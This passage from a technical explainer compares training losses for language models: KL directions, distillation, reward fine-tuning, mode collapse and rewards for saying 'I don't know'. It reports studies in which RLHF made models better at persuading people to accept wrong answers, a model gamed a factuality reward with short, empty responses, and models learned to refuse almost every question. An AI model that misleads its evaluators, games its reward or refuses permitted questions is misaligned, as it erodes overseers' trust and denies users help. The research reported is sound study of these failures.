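Suppose a model matches 90% of the data perfectly and gives the other 10% no probability. The forward KL is infinite, while the total variation distance is 10%. With $c=0.1$ the bound gives 46%, which is loose but usable.

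*Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (Pang and He, 2020) reduces the influence of unlikely tokens instead of dropping whole examples. Its method, GOLD, starts from a model trained in the usual way and treats text generation as reinforcement learning from existing examples. The simplest version weights each token's gradient by the model's probability for that token, with a small lower limit on the weight. This weighting matches the reverse part of MixCE, although Pang and He derive it differently.

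A third loss, TaiLr, aims directly at the total variation distance. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, start from how the two distances react to a single training example $x$:

$$\nabla D(p\,\|\,q)\approx-\frac{\nabla q(x)}{q(x)},\qquad \nabla\text{TV}(p,q)\approx\begin{cases}-\nabla q(x)/p(x)&\text{if }q(x)<p(x)\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

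When the model gives a noisy example almost no probability, the factor $1/q(x)$ is enormous, so the forward KL pulls hard towards the noise. The factor $1/p(x)$ doesn't grow as $q(x)$ shrinks. But $p(x)$ is unknown, as it was for MixCE. Ji and colleagues therefore replace the true distribution at each position with a blend of the observed token and the model's own prediction, in proportions $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$. This gives each token's gradient the weight

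$$\frac{q_t}{\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,q_t}$$

Setting $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary training, and $\gamma=1$ gives the weight used by GOLD. At $\gamma=1$ the loss no longer measures total variation distance properly, because it is lowest when the model always outputs the most common token, even if the source varies.

Suppose that, in the Microsoft headline, a model gives "Upgrade" a probability of 50% and "Thursday" 0.1%. Leaving aside lower limits, the tokens then have these weights:

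| Method | "Upgrade" | "Thursday" |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 1 |
| Loss truncation, if it drops the headline | 0 | 0 |
| GOLD | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| MixCE, $\eta=0.1$ | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| TaiLr, $\gamma=0.1$ | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| TaiLr, $\gamma=0.00001$ | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Loss truncation drops the whole headline, including its useful words, while the other methods act on individual words within it. None of them can distinguish a false word from a true but unexpected one, because they use only the probability the model assigns. For example, a model that has never seen someone's birthday gives the correct date a probability of about 0.3%, so GOLD gives that date a weight of about 0.003 and the model hardly learns it.

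How much this matters depends on the task. Ji and colleagues compared the methods on Gigaword headlines, scored by overlap with the reference, and on stories, scored with Mauve:

| Training | Headlines (ROUGE-L) | Stories (Mauve) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 35.7 | 0.56 |
| Loss truncation | 35.9 | 0.45 |
| GOLD | 35.8 | 0.15 |
| TaiLr | 36.2 | 0.65 |

The methods barely differ on headline generation, where one good answer is enough. A story can continue in many ways, and GOLD concentrated on a few of them. Loss truncation tended to drop long stories because an example's loss adds up over its tokens, so the model wrote stories that were too short. TaiLr did best on stories with $\gamma$ around 0.00001. At that setting, it greatly reduces the weight only of tokens with a probability of about one in 100,000 or less, so it stays very close to cross-entropy.

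TaiLr also did well in a test with a known source, a small network trained on image captions. It made samples more plausible without a measurable loss of coverage. When the source scored the samples, their perplexity was 26.9 with TaiLr and 31.6 with cross-entropy. The two models predicted new text from the source about equally well, with perplexities of 22.4 for TaiLr and 22.6 for cross-entropy.

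### When a teacher supplies the probabilities

Distillation replaces the unknown source with a teacher model, which a student model, often a smaller one, learns to imitate. The teacher can compute a probability for any text, including text the student generates, so developers can calculate the reverse KL without MixCE's approximations. The result is also finite, because softmax keeps the teacher's probabilities above zero.

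*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes methods that apply this to the student's own outputs. The student writes a response, the teacher gives its next-token probabilities at each position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. Unlike MixCE, these methods train the student on text that follows its own mistakes. However, the standard of validity is now the teacher's probabilities, so the student can learn the teacher's false claims, and the teacher's guidance may be unreliable after a mistaken start.

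*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) points out that choosing whether the student or the teacher writes the text is separate from choosing the KL direction. Over whole texts, the reverse KL is averaged over the student's samples and the forward KL over the teacher's. But at each token, developers can compute either direction on either kind of text. They also often compute the KL over only part of the vocabulary. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), for example, uses the reverse KL over 16 tokens per position and ignores the rest, where many implausible tokens are likely to be.

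Zucchet and Linderman tested the choice of KL direction separately from the choice of whose text to train on. They trained a small Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, with larger Qwen3 models as teachers. The forward KL raised the student's entropy and the reverse KL lowered it, whether the teacher or the student wrote the text. Training on the student's own text raised entropy, but this effect was two to three times smaller than that of the KL direction. The narrowing that people often associate with on-policy distillation therefore comes mainly from the reverse KL.

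### Why reverse KL can fail to teach new facts

Narrowing is a drawback when the student has something new to learn. Suppose the teacher assigns 90% probability to the correct name in a news story and 10% to another name. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the student's score for the correct name, depending on the probability the student already assigns to it.

| Student's probability for the correct name | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
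|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The reverse KL pushes on a token in proportion to the student's probability for it, multiplied by a factor that changes slowly. If the student gives the correct name almost no probability, the reverse KL hardly promotes it. Song and Zheng describe a related problem, much like the squeezing effect, with methods that score only the token the student sampled. Lowering the probability of a bad token does little to raise the teacher's most probable token if the student gives that token little probability.

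An experiment in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student that can see the correct answer in its prompt, and both models process that answer token by token. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 400 questions about news from after its training cutoff, then tested it on reworded versions of those questions. They also trained it to call software tools, which it could already do to some extent.

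| Training | Questions about recent news | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 34.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.8% | 60.8% |
| Distillation, forward KL | 38.0% | 66.3% |
| Distillation, reverse KL | 11.0% | 55.7% |

The reverse KL barely taught the model the new facts but worked moderately well on the familiar task. All the training text came from the dataset, so the student's own bad samples can't explain this. Another method in the comparison, which used the forward KL on the student's own responses, reached only 10.3% on the news questions. Switching to the reverse KL or to the student's own responses seems to limit learning to outputs to which the student already assigns high probability. The comparison of KL directions covers one small model, but the gap on the news questions is very large.

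Other recent comparisons are harder to interpret. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), which used responses written by the student, the forward KL scored better than the reverse KL on science questions at most checkpoints. But the two versions also estimated their losses differently, so the direction of the KL may not be the only cause.

In *KDFP*, Swift and Psounis (2026) distilled Pythia models using five settings that ranged from forward to reverse KL. When the student learned only from the teacher's outputs and the true text, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sensible continuations, stayed between 41.5% and 41.6%. When it also learned from the teacher's internal activations, it scored 39.8% with forward KL, 41.5% with reverse KL, and 41.6% with a mixture closer to forward KL. But the student had scored 41.6% before distillation, and HellaSwag doesn't measure how often a model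 writes implausible endings.

Some newer methods use both directions of the KL divergence, depending on which model wrote the text. DistiLLM-2, which Song and Zheng describe, applies the forward KL to the teacher's responses and the reverse KL to the student's. The teacher's responses can then show the student answers it would rarely produce, while the teacher's probabilities penalize bad text from the student. Another method, AOPD, gives the student the teacher's most probable tokens wherever the teacher does not favour the student's token.

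## Fine-tuning with a reward while staying near the original model

A teacher model isn't the only thing that can score a model's own outputs. Developers can also use a reward $R(y)$, a number for each output $y$. The reward might come from a program that runs a database query and checks the result, or from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. If training only maximized the average reward, the best model would produce nothing except the highest-scoring outputs. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model $q_{\text{ref}}$:

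$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[R(y)]-\beta\,D(q\,\|\,q_{\text{ref}})$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference.

### The tilted distribution

Writing out the divergence and collecting the terms gives

$$J(q)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Bigl[\log q(y)-\log\bigl(q_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The quantities $q_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$ don't add up to one. Dividing them by their sum $Z$ turns them into a probability distribution, the tilted distribution:

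$$G(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,q_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},\qquad J(q)=-\beta\,D(q\,\|\,G)+\beta\log Z$$

Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $q$, the objective $J$ is highest when $q=G$, and every update that raises $J$ also lowers the reverse KL from the model to $G$. Training with a reward and a KL penalty is therefore reverse KL training towards the target $G$. Developers choose this target when they set the reward and $\beta$, mostly without examining it. DPO's loss is derived from the same optimum.

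Nobody has to compute $Z$ to train this way. The model generates outputs, and each one changes the parameters according to

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\left(R(y)-\beta\log\frac{q(y)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)\nabla\log q(y)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the reward minus a penalty for how much more probable the output is than under the original model. At the optimum, this term has the same value for every output, so shifting probability from one output to another cannot improve the objective.

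### Four outputs, one of them invalid

Suppose the reference model finishes "chilling a drink using" in four ways, and the reward is 1 for the valid endings and 0 for "fire". The tilted distribution is then:

| Penalty strength | ice | a fridge | snow | fire (invalid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| $\beta=1$ | 64.0% | 26.7% | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 65.7% | 27.4% | 5.5% | 1.5% |
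| $\beta=0.2$ | 66.6% | 27.8% | 5.6% | 0.07% |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 66.7% | 27.8% | 5.6% | 0.0005% |
| Hard filter | 66.7% | 27.8% | 5.6% | 0% |

The tilt divides the odds of an invalid output by $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is finite for any $\beta$ above zero, so "fire" always has some probability. Reducing that probability from 10% to 0.1% requires a $\beta$ of about 0.21.

The hard filter is the limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. It deletes the invalid outputs and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It has the lowest reverse KL to the reference, $-\log 0.9=0.105$, of all models that never produce an invalid output. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2021) treats such filters as a special case. It allows constraints on single outputs or on the distribution as a whole, and looks for the unique model that meets them with the smallest KL divergence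 from the original.

The method keeps every valid output in this example. "Ice" remains twelve times as probable as "snow" at every penalty strength, because outputs with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model. For the same reason, the method never promotes a rare valid answer over a common one.

### When the target itself is narrow

Rewards are often graded. Suppose a reward model gives "ice" 1.0, the other two valid endings 0.9, and "fire" 0. The ratio between two outputs in the tilted distribution is

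$$\frac{G(y_1)}{G(y_2)}=\frac{q_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

With $\beta=0.01$, the gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of "ice" by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. "Ice" then has 99.998% of the probability, so a model that matches this target exactly has lost nearly all its coverage.

This is the central argument of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025). The paper points out that at the common setting of $\beta=0.001$, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one of two outputs more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other, even if the original model rated them equally probable. Mode collapse is then the correct solution to the problem developers posed, and better optimization would only bring the model closer to it.

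*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same tilted distribution, notes that every output keeps a nonzero probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. This is compatible with the previous result, though it appears to contradict it, because an output with a probability of $10^{-43}$ is still possible but will almost never be sampled. The guarantee of nonzero probability also applies equally to invalid outputs.

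A popular remedy is to replace the reverse KL in the penalty with the forward KL, $D(q_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,q)$, to protect coverage. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the target to

$$G_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,q_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-R(y)}$$

where the constant $\Lambda$, which is larger than the highest reward, makes the probabilities add up to one. With the graded rewards, the targets compare as follows:

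| Penalty | ice | a fridge | snow | fire (invalid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, $\beta=0.1$ | 84.5% | 12.9% | 2.6% | 0.0006% |
| Forward KL, $\beta=0.1$ | 81.8% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| Reverse KL, $\beta=0.01$ | 99.998% | 0.002% | 0.0004% | almost 0 |
| Forward KL, $\beta=0.01$ | 97.1% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Both target distributions narrow as $\beta$ falls. Under the forward KL, the probability of lower-scoring outputs falls roughly in proportion to $\beta$ rather than exponentially. This preserves more of "snow" and far more of "fire", because the penalty discourages removing anything the reference model produces. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, in general, training with this penalty doesn't follow a forward KL gradient towards any fixed target, so the usual intuition about mass covering doesn't apply.

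Their own remedy changes the reward. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) picks an anchor $z$, the valid output that the reference model finds most probable, and gives every output above a quality threshold the reward

$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\log\frac{q_{\text{ref}}(z)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The bonus exactly cancels the differences between the probabilities the reference model assigns to the valid endings. With $\beta=0.1$ and "ice" as the anchor, "snow" gets a bonus of 0.25, and each of the three valid endings has a target probability of one third. This target distribution is broad, but it doesn't match how people write, because the method replaces the source's proportions with equal ones.

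GX-Chen and colleagues counted how many clearly different replies Qwen3-1.7B gave in ten attempts at an open-ended request. The original model averaged 4.0, and models trained with two standard algorithms averaged 3.9 and 4.0. Training with MARA gave averages of 4.1 with the reverse KL and 4.6 with the forward KL. Standard errors were about 0.25. On a drug-design task, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than the standard method (6,834 against 6,569), but they covered fewer distinct regions of chemical space (59 against 67).

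*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the collapse to the objective, and describes the KL penalty as a way to counteract it that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which leads to probabilities proportional to reward. Without a KL term, the three valid endings would get 36%, 32% and 32%. An invalid output must score exactly zero to be eliminated, since a reward of even 0.1 would give "fire" a probability of 3.4%.

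### When training misses a broad target

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that a narrow target can't be the whole explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer randomly with 1 or 2, giving both answers the same reward if the format was right. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one run of ordinary training ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the original model favoured. Because the rewards were equal, the target keeps the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s at any $\beta$. It can therefore explain a collapse onto 1 only if the original model hardly ever answered 2, and it can't explain a collapse onto 2. With MARA, many runs came close to an even split.

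The path that training takes may be one reason a fine-tuned model produces a narrow range of outputs. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) shows that reverse KL training can move probability onto a subset of the target's likely outputs within a few steps, even if the model could represent the whole target. Stopping training early may therefore leave the model concentrated on that subset.

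Sampling noise can also reduce a model's entropy. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, all with the same reward, so that the average update is zero. Suppose the model answers 1 and 2 equally often, and chance moves it to 60–40 in either direction. The average of the two cases is still 50–50, but in both the entropy has fallen from 0.693 to 0.673. On average, further random steps lower it more. Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls when its curvature meets a certain condition, and they observed the long-run decline in a small Qwen3 model. The decline occurred even when every sample had a reward of −1, which one might expect to spread probability across more outputs.

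Real reward training has the same kind of noise. A standard way to reduce it is to compare each reward with an average instead of using the reward directly. In experiments, this also slowed the loss of entropy.

Falling entropy isn't proof of lost coverage, however. If $\rho$ is the share of correct answers, then

$$H(q)=h(\rho)+\rho\,H(q^+)+(1-\rho)\,H(q^-)$$

where $q^+$ and $q^-$ are the model's distributions over correct and incorrect answers, and $h(\rho)$ is at most 0.69. Incorrect answers tend to be more varied. If $H(q^+)$ is 10 and $H(q^-)$ is 40, raising accuracy from 50% to 90% cuts the total from 25.7 to 13.3 without removing any correct answer. To detect mode collapse, researchers have to measure the variety among correct answers separately.

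### Whether mass-covering divergences cure the collapse

Two groups blame the reverse KL itself and propose replacing it with mass-covering divergences. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called DPH-RL. Before training, the model attempts each problem eight times, and the problems it nearly always solves go into a retention set. On these, training uses no reward, only a forward KL term (or the Jensen–Shannon divergence) computed on correct answers saved from the original model. On all other problems, training uses the reward and no penalty. Because the saved answers are correct, the forward KL term in effect pulls the model towards the hard filter of the original model, which protects solutions it already had but not its mistakes.

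Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on a dataset called Bird to write database queries, then tested on Bird, on a different set of databases called Spider, and on mathematics. The baseline was GRPO, a standard algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, used here without a KL penalty.

| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, 8–64 attempts |
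|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

With many attempts, a model scores well if at least one answer is right, so these columns reflect coverage. DPH-RL preserved performance on mathematics and recovered about two fifths of the loss on Spider. On Bird itself, it did no better than the reverse KL at 16 attempts. A variant that used every problem for both purposes kept more coverage, 76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider, but its single-answer accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

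DPH-RL also changes which problems get a penalty and which answers the penalty uses, so the table doesn't isolate the direction of the KL. A better test uses a family of divergences in which raising a setting $\alpha$ moves the penalty from near the reverse KL towards the forward KL. As $\alpha$ rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the Spider score rose from 80.1% to 83.6%, so direction seems to matter. But at 0.2 the mathematics average was already 57.9%, far above the 48.5% of the ordinary reverse KL penalty. Much of the protection on mathematics probably comes from the rest of DPH-RL's design.

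*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DMPO, which adds a matching term to GRPO. For each prompt, the model generates a group of answers. Each answer's target share is proportional to $e^{R/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is now a temperature, and its share under the model is proportional to the exponential of its average log probability per token. Training reduces the squared difference between the two shares. The paper describes this as an approximation to the forward KL that avoids its unstable gradients.

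DMPO was tested on ten hard optimization problems shown as images, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. Each solution was scored against one from a good conventional algorithm. DMPO scored 43.1%, GRPO 38.4%, and the matching term alone 38.5%. On six mathematics tests, DMPO averaged 44.5% and GRPO 42.5%.

These scores measure the quality of solutions, not their variety, and DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's. Averaging log probabilities per token may explain the lower entropy. If two answers of 400 tokens, roughly the length DMPO produced, have rewards that differ by 0.1, then with $\alpha=1$ a perfect match requires their average log probabilities per token to differ by 0.1. The answer with the higher reward must then be $e^{40}$ times as likely as the other, so the target distribution is extremely narrow by the standard of GX-Chen and colleagues. DMPO may well be a better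 optimizer, but its results are weak evidence that covering more modes caused the gains.

Other evidence favours the reverse KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the reverse KL worked better than the forward KL on mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, probably because the forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits the reverse KL with preserving a model's earlier knowledge. DPH-RL's seemingly opposite finding is compatible with this, because the forward KL's effect on forgetting depends on which distribution it is measured from. In the textbook's comparison, the forward KL pulls the model towards new training data and away from what it knew, whereas in DPH-RL it pulls the model back towards its own earlier answers.

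### Adding the pretraining loss

An older mixture protects general ability with ordinary text. OpenAI used it in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Reward training had lowered the model's scores on several standard language tests, so they added the pretraining loss to the objective:

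$$J(q)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining data}}[\log q(x)]$$

Adding this term reduced the drops in test performance and worked better than raising $\beta$, which sacrificed more reward. The term preserves the model's ability to predict ordinary text, including skills that the reward prompts never exercise. It doesn't ensure validity, because the same training loss teaches a model to guess people's birthdays.

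### Penalizing drift only among correct answers

The ordinary KL penalty also discourages improvement. In the example with "fire", a model that removes the invalid ending and changes nothing else still incurs a divergence of 0.105. Huang and colleagues therefore propose a conditional KL penalty, which compares only the distributions over correct answers:

$$D(q^+\,\|\,q_{\text{ref}}^+)$$

The conditional penalty is zero for the hard filter, which also earns the highest possible reward when rewards are 0 or 1. The hard filter is therefore an optimum at any penalty strength, whereas with the ordinary penalty the optimum approaches the hard filter only as $\beta$ goes to zero. If the model instead gave 90% probability to "ice", 7% to "a fridge" and 3% to "snow", the conditional penalty would be 0.155.

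The method computes $\log(q/q_{\text{ref}})$ for each correct answer in a group and subtracts the average of these values. A gain shared by all correct answers cancels out, so the method penalizes only shifts in probability from some correct answers to others. The penalty does not apply to wrong answers or to groups with fewer than two correct answers.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems. A conditional penalty of strength 1 preserved about as much variety among correct answers as an ordinary penalty of strength 0.3, and gave consistently higher accuracy. Training without a penalty did best on problems similar to the training set but collapsed on much harder ones. Variety isn't perfectly preserved, because outputs share the network's parameters and a change to one affects others. The evidence so far comes from one small model, on problems whose answers a program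 can check.

### When the reward misjudges validity

All these targets depend on the reward. Suppose a reward model gives the three valid endings 1.0 but "fire" 1.1, perhaps because it sounds confident. The table shows the target probability of "fire" under the ordinary penalty:

| Penalty strength | Correct reward (0 for "fire") | Mistaken reward (1.1 for "fire") |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta=1$ | 3.9% | 10.9% |
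| $\beta=0.1$ | 0.0005% | 23.2% |
| $\beta=0.01$ | almost 0 | 99.96% |

Weakening the KL penalty removes the invalid output, "fire", if the reward is correct, but makes it nearly certain if the reward is slightly wrong. The penalty therefore also limits the effect of errors in the reward, but only by keeping "fire" near its original 10%. MARA would raise it to 25%, because it gives every output above the threshold an equal share. If a checker wrongly accepted "fire" and gave it the same reward as the others, the conditional penalty would keep it at 10%, because it would treat "fire" as a correct answer.

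Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this kind of failure in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models with a standard reward pipeline and gave people a few minutes per item to judge whether the answers were correct. Training made the answers more convincing without making the models better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems.

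## Penalising wrong answers and crediting "I don't know"

Many reward functions give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 on average and abstaining scores 0, so a model does best by always guessing. Developers can change this by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer.

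### When answering pays

Let $c$ be the chance that the model's answer is right. The expected reward for answering is

$$c-\lambda(1-c)=(1+\lambda)\,c-\lambda$$

Abstaining earns 0, so the model should answer only if

$$c>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

This rule goes back to Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, who studied pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. The table gives the expected reward for answering under three penalties:

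| Chance of being right | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=3$ | $\lambda=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | −1.4 | −5.0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Threshold for answering | 50% | 75% | 90% |

A penalty of 1/364 cancels the expected gain from guessing a birthday at random. Larger penalties matter when the model partly knows the answer.

Some developers also give a reward, $s$, for abstaining. The threshold then becomes $(\lambda+s)/(1+\lambda)$, so crediting "I don't know" and penalizing errors both make the model more cautious.

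### How the reward becomes an update

Most of the experiments below use GRPO, which turns the rewards in each group of answers into advantages:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The table shows the advantages, with $\lambda=1$, in three invented groups of eight answers that each contain one "I don't know".

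| Other seven answers | Reward | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 right, 1 wrong | Right-or-wrong | +0.58 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| 6 right, 1 wrong | Three-outcome | +0.54 | −2.33 | −0.90 |
| 2 right, 5 wrong | Right-or-wrong | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 right, 5 wrong | Three-outcome | +1.60 | −0.73 | +0.44 |
| 7 wrong | Right-or-wrong | – | 0 | 0 |
| 7 wrong | Three-outcome | – | −0.38 | +2.65 |

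Under the right-or-wrong reward, the advantage of "I don't know" is negative when the group contains a right answer and zero otherwise, so over many updates the model stops giving that response. Under the three-outcome reward, its advantage is positive whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches the 50% threshold.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, compared these two rewards and saw abstention fall quickly to almost zero under the right-or-wrong version. They also tested an older method, R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to every question that it failed in all of 256 attempts. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over four question-answering benchmarks, without access to documents:

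| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Three-outcome reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

R-Tuning and the three-outcome reward made the model abstain about equally often. R-Tuning removed right and wrong answers in about the same proportion, while the three-outcome reward mainly removed wrong ones. When the model was given retrieved documents, the three-outcome reward cut wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8% and raised right ones from 37.7% to 44.4%. The right-or-wrong reward raised right answers further, to 52.2%, but nearly all the rest, 47.7%, were wrong.

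### Rewarding answers that contain no errors

A long answer makes many claims, so a grader can't simply mark it right or wrong. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward. A second language model compares the whole response with documents from the web, and the response earns 1 if nothing in it contradicts the documents and 0 otherwise.

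"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a right answer. In the formula above, $\lambda=0$ and $s=1$, which puts the threshold at 100%, so the reward alone never favours answering over abstaining. The KL penalty keeps the model answering, because the smallest change that gets the reward is to keep right answers and replace wrong ones. With a weaker penalty, the model exploited the reward by writing very short, uninformative responses.

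The researchers trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, telling it to say "I don't know" when uncertain:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% | 22.3% |
| After training | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% | 40.2% |

The model lost about one in eight of its right answers and more than six in ten of its wrong answers. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. A graded reward for the share of supported claims also reduced errors, but it made the model's text vaguer. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with the graded reward, but only to 53.9 with the binary reward.

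### How sensitive models are to the reward

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the reward at 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. Each cell shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

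| Reward for abstaining | Ideal threshold | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Granite went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining within a narrow range of rewards for abstaining. The switch lost it little reward. At a reward of 0.3, always abstaining earns 0.30 per question, and the behaviour Granite learned at a reward of 0 would have earned only 0.32. Qwen answers more questions correctly, so it would lose more by always abstaining. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Even so, Qwen's results at a reward of 0 are disappointing, since it gave as many wrong answers as before training and fewer right ones.

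Granite had the opposite difficulty on open-ended mathematics problems. It abstained on only 0.03% of them before training, so the sampled groups almost never contained an "I don't know" to reinforce. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 46% to 66% and left it with no abstentions. Jha and colleagues also tried fine-tuning it before reinforcement learning, on data in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version got 35% right and 26% wrong, a net score of 9 points at $\lambda=1$, compared with 32 for the version that never abstained.

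### How models come to abstain on everything

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, traced a more serious collapse to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, like the bottom one in the table of advantages. Early in training, these were the most common kind of group in which abstention could gain or lose. "I don't know" always gains in these groups, and the size of its reward makes no difference. If abstaining earned −0.99 instead of 0, its advantage among seven wrong answers would still be 2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between the rewards.

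With small training batches, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct soon abstained on every question. All the rewards in a group were then equal, so all the advantages were zero and learning stopped. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, found a more extreme case in a model that searches Wikipedia before answering. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for refusing, so the model should have answered whenever its chance of being right exceeded 5%. The model got 49% of questions right when trained without the refusal reward, but refused 99.9% of them when trained with it. Unlike Granite's abstention, this was far from the best available policy. Fine-tuning the model beforehand on 5,000 examples of successful searching kept it from refusing nearly every question.

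Failing at hard questions shouldn't by itself stop a model from answering easy ones. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how it can. They write the probability of answering as $\sigma(v)$, with the same function $\sigma$ as in the DPO loss. Let $v_0$ be the value of $v$ before training. For a question with chance $c$, the reward and the KL penalty push $v$ by

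$$\sigma'(v)\bigl[(1+\lambda)c-\lambda\bigr]\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\beta\,\sigma'(v)\,(v-v_0)$$

Both contain the factor $\sigma'(v)=\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, which is close to zero when the model hardly ever answers. Suppose that $\lambda=3$ and $\beta=0.01$, that the model originally answered 88% of the time, and that it would be right 95% of the time on this question:

| Current probability of answering | Push from the reward | Push from the KL penalty |
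|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.084 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.008 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01% | 0.00008 | 0.00001 |

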